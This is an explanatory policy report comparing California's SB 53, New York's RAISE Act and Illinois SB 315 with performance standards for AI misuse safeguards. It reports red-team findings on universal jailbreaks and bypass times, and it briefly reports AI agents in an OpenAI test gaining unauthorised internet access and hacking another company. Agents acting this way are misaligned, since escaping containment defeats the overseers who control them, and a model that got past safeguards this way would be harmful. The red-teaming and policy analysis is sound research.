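# Frontier AI transparency laws compared with performance standards for misuse safeguards

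## Two ways to regulate misuse safeguards, and why US states chose disclosure

Frontier AI transparency laws are US state statutes that require the largest AI developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. California has enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and Illinois SB 315. The statutes apply mainly to a few companies with very large models and revenues, and address harm on the scale of dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

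One route to such harm is misuse, as when a user asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network. Developers try to stop their models from giving this help. Under the three laws, each developer decides how strong its safeguards will be and writes that decision down. The alternative is a safeguard performance standard, a legal rule that sets a measured level of resistance to misuse that a model must reach.

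### What safeguards do and how they fail

A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops users from getting dangerous help from a model. Developers usually use several at once. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes three layers: the company trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers (separate programs that screen for forbidden content), and looks for abuse offline so that it can disrupt the people responsible. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of forbidden requests, so an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each question.

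The best public evidence on how well safeguards withstand attacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body of about 100 staff that attacks models and passes its findings to the developers but has no power to regulate them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 systems and reported vulnerabilities in every one. A companion summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, reports that the team found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

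The effort needed to bypass safeguards has risen steeply in some cases. The institute tested the biological misuse safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. An expert bypassed those on the first model in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Bypassing those on the second took more than 7 hours and a newly invented attack. The institute expected a novice to need far longer. It also warned that a model's compliance does not show that its answer was accurate or that a beginner could use it, so these times measure the strength of the safeguards and only indirectly the danger to the public.

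Later tests fit the pattern. When the institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including extended tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. By May 2026, the institute had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

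In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. It estimated that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack that FAR.AI ran, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a lower bound on the cost of an attack, so a better-funded attacker might still succeed.

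No safeguard is complete, for several reasons. A safeguard has to withstand every attempt by an attacker, who can keep trying. Many requests also have both honest and harmful uses. The institute suggests that categories with fewer benign uses may be easier to defend, since blocking them affects legitimate users less. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are even harder to protect because a user can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off the other safeguards.

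Across the systems in one public attack competition, the institute found almost no correlation between general capability and robustness (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). It judged that the effort and money a developer had put into its defences mattered most. That makes safeguards a plausible object for law, since a statute can change how much effort a company makes. The institute does not expect strong defences to prevent all misuse, but it values them because they give governments and other defenders time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widespread.

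### Two designs for a law

Suppose a legislature requires a state-approved team to attack each model for forty hours before its developer releases it, and allows the release only if the team finds no universal jailbreak for requests about biological weapons. An imaginary company, Northgate, submits its model, and the team finds such a jailbreak in the twelfth hour. Northgate must then strengthen its safeguards and return for another test, regardless of its intentions, its budget or the quality of its paperwork.

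Now suppose a neighbouring state requires only that Northgate publish a safety plan and follow it. Northgate's plan commits the company to hire outside testers for forty hours before each release and to have senior managers review the results. The testers get past the model's safeguards in the twelfth hour. The managers review the finding, judge the remaining risk acceptable and release the model. Northgate has obeyed the law, but it would have broken it by skipping the test, even if its model had the strongest safeguards on the market.

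The first state's rule is harder to draft because the state must choose the test, the testers and the pass mark. The pass mark can also mislead. A rule might allow an attack success rate of 1%, meaning that up to 1% of jailbreak attempts in a test obtain the forbidden help. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, a person who made 100 of them would have a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of getting through at least once. The rule would therefore also have to specify how many attempts the model must withstand.

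In a 2003 article, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguished technology, performance and management rules. A technology rule prescribes the means, for instance by requiring every developer to run a classifier over every answer. A performance rule prescribes the result and leaves the means to the firm, as in the forty-hour test. A management rule requires the firm to study its own risks, write procedures against them and keep those procedures current. A framework law, the kind that California, New York and Illinois have passed, is a management rule that also requires publication.

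Regulators have used management rules in industries where plants differ from one another, such as food processing and chemicals. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is similar. A regulator who writes a fixed standard needs a fairly stable class of products and a good understanding of what goes wrong with them. General-purpose models change quickly, people use them for almost anything, and the developer knows far more about them than the state does. Coglianese and Crum write that even a rule that specifies only results will often be difficult, because the outputs of concern may be too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor.

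They allow for exceptions, however. An AI-assisted braking system could reasonably have to pass the same test as any other brake. A law might also require a chatbot to respond to requests for self-harm instructions in a set way, such as by giving a crisis line number. Much of the dispute over safeguard standards is about whether resistance to jailbreaks is more like the brake or like general-purpose AI as a whole. The case of biological misuse favours the comparison with the brake, because it is a narrow category of request and the UK institute already measures resistance to it in hours of expert work.

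But misuse safeguards, unlike brakes, face opponents who invent new ways to defeat them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts by attacking its earlier models, which is partly why those models score lower. *Path to Astra* gives refusal rates on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A state that wrote such a figure into law would have to keep updating the attacks used to measure it.

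Scholars who favor management rules also call for more than publication. Coglianese and Crum compare such rules to a leash, which protects bystanders only while somebody holds it. They list possible features that include outside audits, access for regulators to a firm's documents and, for the riskiest systems, official approval of the plan itself. How much of this the states would include was a central question in the legislative fight that followed.

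### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it would also have required companies to assess whether their models might cause mass deaths or disable essential public systems, undergo annual third-party audits, and maintain a "kill switch" to shut a model down.

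SB 1047 was not a performance standard for safeguards, because it contained no jailbreak test or pass mark. But under a duty of care, a court can judge whether a company's precautions were good enough, and the company cannot settle the question just by showing that it followed its own plan.

OpenAI's leadership opposed the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress also wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, unusually for a state measure, and described the concerns behind it as "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology industry association CCIA, summarises his reasons as being that the bill was too broadly written and not appropriately based on risk. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might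 be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to large systems even when they performed basic functions. He feared it would give the public a false sense of security.

Part of that objection applies equally to the law he signed a year later, which also selects models by the computing power used to train them. The two differed in how much they required of the developers they covered.

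### The California Report and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models was led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, released in draft in March 2025 and in final form on 17 June, based its principles on "trust but verify" and took no position on any particular bill. *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, a news article published the week of the final report, described the proposal as a framework with more transparency and more independent scrutiny of models. Under this approach, companies would keep designing their own safety measures, and outsiders would have the means to check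 them.

Wiener already had a smaller bill before the legislature, SB 53, which would protect whistleblowers in AI companies and plan a public computing cluster. On 9 July 2025 he expanded it to require the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with redactions to protect intellectual property, and to report the most critical incidents. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented these duties as an application of the working group's approach. Wiener also pointed out that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary commitments to test their models and maintain safety protocols. The bill would turn those commitments into law and so hold competitors to the same requirements.

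The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 in September as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations, and as much narrower than SB 1047. The state Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It dropped SB 1047's requirements for a kill switch and compulsory audits. The "verify" part of "trust but verify" therefore depends on what companies publish or report, and on employees who are willing to speak up.

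### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature started with a stricter bill. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required an annual independent audit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that summer that the RAISE Act, SB 53 and a Michigan bill all departed from the most controversial parts of SB 1047, such as liability for developers, but that their differences showed the debate was still open.

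New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed a version that follows California's closely. According to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley, the amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployments, the annual audit, and a section that protected employees who raise safety concerns. They also replaced the "safety and security protocol" with California's "frontier AI framework", the statutory name for the document in which a developer states how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

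The deleted ban was the closest either state came to enacting a rule about results. It specified no test, and a developer could have argued at length over what "unreasonable" meant. But it would have let an official argue that a company should not have released a model with weak safeguards, even if the company's own plan permitted the release.

New York's act does differ from California's. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), will administer it. DIGIT has broad power to write rules under the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements.

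Illinois enacted the third of these laws, SB 315. By October 2026, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), had grouped the three states together as basing their oversight on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, finds signs of an emerging consensus on this model and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws.

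### The argument over disclosure

Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives a similar rationale, in which the state begins with structured disclosure to collect the evidence that later regulation will need, without freezing a technology of great economic and scientific value. On this view, nobody yet knows enough to write a good standard, and disclosure is a way to learn. The argument is strongest where disclosure yields facts that outsiders can compare, but Brookings itself asks whether the reports will contain meaningful information or become boilerplate.

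Politics also favored disclosure. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and noted that it largely matched what the company already did. OpenAI and Google did not oppose it, though both stressed that they wanted federal law to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Some venture capital investors worried about indirect costs for the startups they fund. A law that mostly codifies existing practice attracts less resistance, but for the same reason it may change less. For a company that already publishes a plan, the main effect is to make the commitments in that plan harder to drop.

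Critics see the narrowing as a concession to the industry. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by technology companies had weakened SB 53 and that provisions on safety and liability had been traded away. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, told the New York Times more broadly that companies "can’t be left to mark their own homework."

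The criticism grew in the summer of 2026, after AI agents in an internal OpenAI test gained unauthorised access to the internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face. A California official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that the vetoed bill would have let the state begin setting up mandatory audits. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, also called the veto a mistake, saying that in national security "you don't wait for an attack and then decide".

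These are judgements about a law that never took effect, and two of the three men had written bills that were vetoed or cut back. The incident was also a failure to contain agents during a test, not a jailbreak by an outside user, so it bears more directly on audits and incident reports than on the strength of misuse safeguards. SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of care and required an auditor, but it would not have required safeguards to meet a measured level of resistance to misuse.

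Representative Ro Khanna, one of SB 1047's congressional critics, still wants AI regulated at the federal level, by a national AI safety institute. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, answered critics by pointing to SB 53, which she said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But SB 53 does not give the agency that administers it rulemaking power like that in New York's law, so the California legislature would have to set any binding level of jailbreak resistance.

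## Which developers, models and misuses the laws cover

Whether these laws apply to a developer depends mostly on the computing power used to develop its largest model and the revenue of its corporate group. If they do apply, the definition of catastrophic risk determines whether they are relevant to a particular jailbreak.

### Counting the computing power

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to foundation models, which are models trained on broad data, with general outputs and many possible uses. A foundation model counts as a "frontier model" if its training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. A model built only to design proteins would probably fall outside the law, however large or dangerous it was, because its outputs are not general.

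The cumulative count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. Suppose Northgate, the imaginary company, trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, and then uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so Northgate now has a frontier model. JD Supra's compliance guide *California SB 53* therefore advises companies to begin by listing every model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and estimating the running total.

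How the laws apply is less obvious when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a small firm downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and fine-tunes it with a tiny fraction of that. The modified model exceeds the compute threshold, but the firm is probably not a frontier developer. SB 53 reserves that term for a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power, and the firm used very little. New York's act has the same clause. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has a shorter version that leaves slightly more room to count the original training run. None of the three laws kept SB 1047's separate, lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuned models.

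A person who fine-tunes a model to remove its trained refusals will usually have no duties under these laws. The original developer still has to consider that someone might do this, because SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify.

*More on SB 53*, a critical commentary, raises the question of whether the original developer would also have to publish a new transparency report after a stranger substantially changed its model, perhaps without its knowledge. The enacted text places that duty on a frontier developer that itself deploys the modified version, so a stranger's changes should not trigger it, although the statute could have been clearer.

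The threshold will also cover more models as training runs grow. JD Supra reports a projection of around 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training runs, considers computing power a useful proxy for capability, but it warns that a fixed threshold will either cover a large number of models or have to be raised over time.

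California can't raise the threshold by regulation. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year, and the legislature decides whether to make them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general redefine which developers are covered. *SB 53* (2025), the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the removal of that power among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

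### Counting the revenue

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Revenue from any line of business counts, so a frontier developer that earns $40 million a year but belongs to a retailer with $2 billion in sales is a large frontier developer.

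The law firm Steptoe suggests in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* that affiliates could include major investors. An investor would count only if it had control. SB 53 does not define control, so a large minority stake with board seats could lead to a dispute.

The test measures sales, but a company can train a very capable model before it sells much. If Northgate were independent, with $10 billion from investors and few customers, it could build the most capable model in the world and still not count as large. The $100 million threshold in the July 2025 committee amendments would have covered such a company sooner.

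The duties that bear on safeguards fall almost entirely on large developers. Frontier developers of any size must publish a short transparency report when they release a model, with details such as the supported languages, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also forbid frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who raise safety concerns. In California, that protection covers warnings about any of the developer's foundation models, including those below the computing threshold.

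Only a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must also summarise its risk assessments in its transparency reports and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. A smaller frontier developer could therefore release a model without misuse safeguards and breach no framework duty. If it neglected the duties it does have, it would not face these laws' civil penalties, because they apply only to large developers.

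None of the statutes names a company. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples, and a statement from the Illinois sponsor's caucus, *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, refers to the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy's guide, *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act explained*, adds a handful of others and notes that the law does not directly cover businesses that only license those companies' models. A bank that builds a customer chatbot on a licensed model has no duties under SB 53, even if customers can jailbreak the chatbot.

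These lists are informed guesses, because outsiders usually cannot check how much computing power a company used. Official lists may soon replace them. Under the text the Illinois Senate passed, large developers must file a disclosure statement from 2027, and the state will publish the names of those that do. New York also requires large developers to register.

The thresholds in the Illinois act are "materially identical" to those in California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. A company covered in one of these states will therefore almost certainly be covered in the others if it has a link to those states. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Any chatbot sold nationwide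 would meet that condition. The act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic AI research, and Empire AI, a research computing consortium. California's SB 53 has no such exemption, though few universities could afford a training run large enough to be covered.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Large developers' frameworks must address catastrophic risk. The three states define this in the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm in one of three listed ways. The harm doesn't need to have happened, so a jailbreak can reveal a catastrophic risk whether a tester finds it in a laboratory or a criminal uses it. The model also doesn't have to be the only cause of the harm.

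The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property damage and losses above $1 billion. Intangible property counts, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not. All the harm must arise from a "single incident". The version of SB 53 described in the committee's July analysis set the casualty figure at 100, but it also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct". That wording would have mattered for misuse that causes many small losses. If criminals used a jailbroken model to cheat 200,000 people of $6,000 each, the losses would total $1.2 billion, but a developer could now argue that this was 200,000 incidents.

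The model must also be doing something on the statutory list. One entry is giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This fits jailbreaks well because it covers help that a model gives to somebody else, even if the user plans the attack and asks all the questions. The statute does not define "expert-level", but a jailbreak that produced only textbook chemistry would fall short. Conventional explosives are not on the list, even though a large bomb can kill more than 50 people.

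Another entry is a model evading the control of its developer or user. Including every jailbreak here is a weak reading, even though a jailbroken model does what its developer tried to prevent. The statute describes evasion by the model, but in a jailbreak the user gets around the developer's controls and the model complies with the user. If every jailbreak qualified, the conditions that the legislature wrote for weapons and cyberattacks would also have little purpose.

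The remaining entry covers cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft when a model commits them with no meaningful human oversight. Theft includes theft by false pretence, so an agent that defrauded a bank of more than $1 billion on its own would qualify. Ordinary fraud committed with a chatbot's help would not qualify. Neither would harassment or sexual imagery, which are not on the list and fall far below the harm threshold.

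The definition excludes some risks even when the harm is large enough. These include risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and risks from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The exclusion that matters most for jailbreaks covers information that the public can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model. Northgate therefore could not excuse its model's answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model gathers facts from hundreds of papers and arranges them into a usable plan. The September committee analysis describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students got past the safeguards of several chatbots and, within an hour, obtained organised guidance on potential pandemic agents. A developer could argue that such material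 comes from published research. A regulator could reply that nobody had published it in that form, and that the organisation is what a beginner lacks. The regulator seems to have the better argument, but the statute does not settle the question.

### Cyberattacks that a person directs

If a hacker jailbreaks a model and uses it to attack a power company, making each decision herself, the attack appears to fall outside the statute's definition, whatever damage it does. The definition requires the model's conduct to have "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and to be "either a cyberattack" or one of the listed crimes. The words about oversight come before "either", so they apply to cyberattacks as well as to the listed crimes.

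The verb supports the same reading. The model must be "engaging in" the attack, while the weapons clause just above it refers to "providing" assistance. Lawmakers could have used "providing" again if they had wanted to cover help for a human hacker.

They had used it earlier. The July draft listed the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as a separate dangerous capability, with no condition about human involvement. By September the bill had dropped "assist" and placed cyberattacks under the oversight condition. The September analysis says only that the bill narrowed and refined its definitions, which doesn't explain this particular change. Still, a court that compared the drafts would have good reason to think the change was deliberate. SB 1047 had also been broader, since it counted damage from a model that gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure.

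Most commentators read the final text this way. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes the clause as covering an "autonomous cyberattack", and *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), summarises it as "autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks". Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) also attaches the oversight condition to cyberattacks. The most explicit is *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 post on the blog of disclose.io, which speaks for independent security researchers. It calls a human-directed engagement "plainly outside" the California wording. The post is referring to authorised security tests, but the wording it relies on does not distinguish a hired tester from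 a criminal.

Some evidence points the other way. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* describes the bill as dealing with models' ability to "enable" cybersecurity crimes, though a short news summary is weak evidence about a legal condition. The statute itself is better evidence, because the legislature expressed concern in its findings about "malicious uses", including "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking", and directed courts to construe the act liberally. A lawyer for the state could also argue that "oversight" and "supervision" suggest responsible control, which a criminal steering her own attack does not provide.

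This argument is respectable but would probably fail. A court can use a finding to choose between two meanings of an unclear word, but it could much less easily use one to remove a condition that the legislature wrote into the definition. The argument is weaker still in New York, whose act repeats the concern about catastrophic risks but omits the words about malicious uses and hacking. The text that the Illinois Senate passed has no findings.

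The main uncertainty is how much supervision counts as "meaningful". If a user jailbroke an agent, named a target and came back two days later, the attack would probably be covered, because nobody oversaw the agent's conduct even though the user chose the crime. If she had approved every step without reading it, the answer would be less clear. Oddly, the clause is less likely to cover an attacker who supervises the agent more closely. It also means that the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 is relevant under the statute mainly because it worked on extended agent tasks.

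The gap may be smaller in practice than the text suggests. The disclose.io post argues that developers apply safeguards to a capability because they often cannot tell an attacker from a defender when a request arrives. A company that must guard against autonomous attacks will therefore tend to refuse or filter similar requests from human hackers too. But it would do so by choice, because the definition of catastrophic risk does not clearly require its framework to cover human-directed hacking.

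### Five cases

The table applies the definition to five imaginary misuses of a large developer's model.

| Misuse | Is the possible harm large enough? | Is the model's conduct on the list? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbroken model gives a group expert-level help to release a chemical weapon in a stadium | Yes | Yes, as weapons help | Inside, unless similar information is public elsewhere |
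| A user jailbreaks an agent and leaves it alone to attack a power company, causing $2 billion in property damage | Yes | Yes, as an unsupervised cyberattack | Inside |
| A hacker causes the same damage with a jailbroken model's help, but directs every step | Yes | Apparently not | Apparently outside |
| Fraudsters use a jailbroken model to write messages that cheat pensioners of $3 million | No | No, because people run the scheme | Outside |
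| A user gets a jailbroken model to make sexual images of a former partner | No | No | Outside |

The results are the same in New York and Illinois, although the dates differ. Most of the Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but its framework duty starts a year later. Until then, Illinois will not require developers to have a plan for the stadium case, though SB 53 already requires one from the large frontier developers it covers.

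Other states have drafted the cyberattack clause differently. Connecticut has enacted a fourth law with the same oversight condition. It defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access that impairs data or a system, which excludes authorised security tests. A pending Michigan bill, HB 4668, covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by" a foundation model. This would include an attack in which a hacker directs every step, but the bill's threshold is higher than California's, at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

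## Writing the safeguard commitments in a safety framework

A large frontier developer's first major task under these laws is to write its safety framework. The statutes list the subjects the framework must cover, and the developer decides what to promise on each.

### The ten required subjects

The California Legislature listed ten subjects in SB 53, and New York and Illinois adopted the list almost unchanged. Five of the ten relate directly to misuse safeguards.

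| What the framework must describe | Bearing on misuse safeguards |
|---|---|
| Use of national and international standards and industry best practice | Indirect. A company could adopt a published test this way. |
| Capability thresholds for spotting models that could pose a catastrophic risk | Direct. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. |
| Mitigations that follow from the threshold assessments | Direct. These include refusal training, filters and account monitoring. |
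| Review of whether mitigations are adequate, before release or extensive internal use | Direct. Somebody has to judge whether the safeguards suffice. |
| Use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Direct. Outsiders can attack the safeguards. |
| Updates to the framework | Indirect. An update can strengthen or weaken a promise. |
| Security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Direct. A thief who has the weights can strip out the refusals and run the model without filters. |
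| Response to critical safety incidents | Indirect. An incident may expose a weak safeguard. |
| Internal governance | Indirect. Somebody has to make sure that staff follow the plan. |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models | Slight. The main concern is models that get around oversight. |

Most of the direct subjects are steps in one process. Suppose Northgate sets its threshold at the ability to help a person with basic laboratory training make a known biological weapon. When a new model reaches that threshold, Northgate adds filters, hires outsiders to attack them, and asks a senior manager whether the results are good enough for release. If Northgate had set the threshold too high, it would have taken none of these steps, and the model might have been released with only ordinary refusal training.

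California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The text from the New York State Senate (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The difference could matter for a framework made up mostly of general statements. If Northgate wrote only that it "uses outside testers where appropriate", it would have described an approach but would struggle to call that a detailed account of what it does. Since most large developers will probably write one document for all three states, New York's wording may set the level of detail in all three from January 2027.

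But none of the laws sets a minimum result for safeguards, so a company could comply by describing a weak test in detail. The closest thing to a standard is the undefined word "adequacy" in the subject about reviewing mitigations. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that safety would partly depend on developers "taking due care", but it did not make this a duty. It also called for "standardized, and objective reporting" without giving companies a template or a common test.

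Lawmakers in California and New York had considered requiring more. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the final bill dropped requirements to disclose testing. According to Cooley, New York's original act required companies to have a safety protocol that specified protections against critical harm and detailed their testing procedures.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 "vague" on safety. It notes that the law does not mandate red teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, or specify how companies should test their guardrails. It concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". This fairly describes the law's list of required disclosures but leaves out the duty to comply. Once a company publishes an intention in its framework, the attorney general can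 seek a penalty if the company does not carry it out. How much this duty achieves depends on how the company worded its intention.

SB 53 may also require a framework to have some minimum content. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and a company that fails to publish a "compliant document" faces a penalty. The state could argue that a page of aspirations contains no protocols. That argument would be much weaker against a company that describes a real procedure, even if the procedure ends with the company judging for itself whether the risk is acceptable. The large developers' frameworks mostly describe procedures of this kind.

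### What the companies promise about jailbreaks

OpenAI published its framework under SB 53, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It also keeps an older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, which it described when announcing the new document as still "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its "frontier AI framework", so a promise that appears only in the older policy would be harder to enforce, although the state could point out that OpenAI itself describes the two documents as together setting out its practices.

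In its new framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) is above acceptable levels, unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". The section on safety mitigations gives no figure for resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI is much more specific about dangerous capabilities. For example, a model reaches the middle of three tiers for chemical and biological risk if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. Readers can therefore tell roughly when OpenAI thinks stronger protection is necessary, but not how strong it has to be.

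In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, and that the company's leadership then decides. OpenAI also promises to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might undermine that conclusion. An investigator could fairly easily check whether this document exists, but that would not show whether its reasoning was good.

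OpenAI said its 2025 update strengthened the requirements behind the phrase "sufficiently minimize". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* disagreed, calling the standard for highly capable models "super vague". It approved of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

Google gives a fuller account of how it decides what is acceptable. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to release a model with dangerous misuse capabilities if it judges that its safeguards have "brought the residual risk of harm to an acceptable level". The company considers how effective the safeguards are, how widely it will release the model, how often related harm has occurred, and what other public models can do. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similarly capable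 models have few safeguards.

This reasoning makes sense for a single release, because refusing a question does little good if a rival's model will answer it. But if every company reasoned this way, the weakest safeguards on the market would lower the level that all of them considered acceptable. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is stricter on a related point, since a developer cannot discount information merely because another AI model provides it. Google can still take rivals into account when it decides whether its safeguards suffice, because the statute leaves that decision to the company.

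For its most dangerous capability levels, Google also prepares a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A review of the document, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found it better overall than the previous version but still reliant on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

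xAI's framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, permits a release only if the company finds the risks "acceptable" (xAI, 2026). xAI describes "robustly resisting attempted manipulation and adversarial attacks" as an objective for its models, which is weaker than a promise because a company can sincerely pursue an objective and miss it. xAI also writes that it "may utilize" benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) to measure how well its models resist helping with weapons of mass destruction, which leaves it free not to use any.

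Two consecutive sentences in xAI's section on accepting risk are identical to sentences in OpenAI's framework, which came out a month earlier. The sentences commit each company to reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI sets out its tiers in tables, but xAI's document has no such tiers, so a reader can't tell what xAI has committed to review.

Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 as well as its older Responsible Scaling Policy. In a summary of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic writes that it "will implement additional safeguards around security and deployment" when models reach certain capability thresholds, and describes these safeguards as proportionate to the risk. The word "additional" means that Anthropic must add something, but a single weak filter would count as an additional safeguard.

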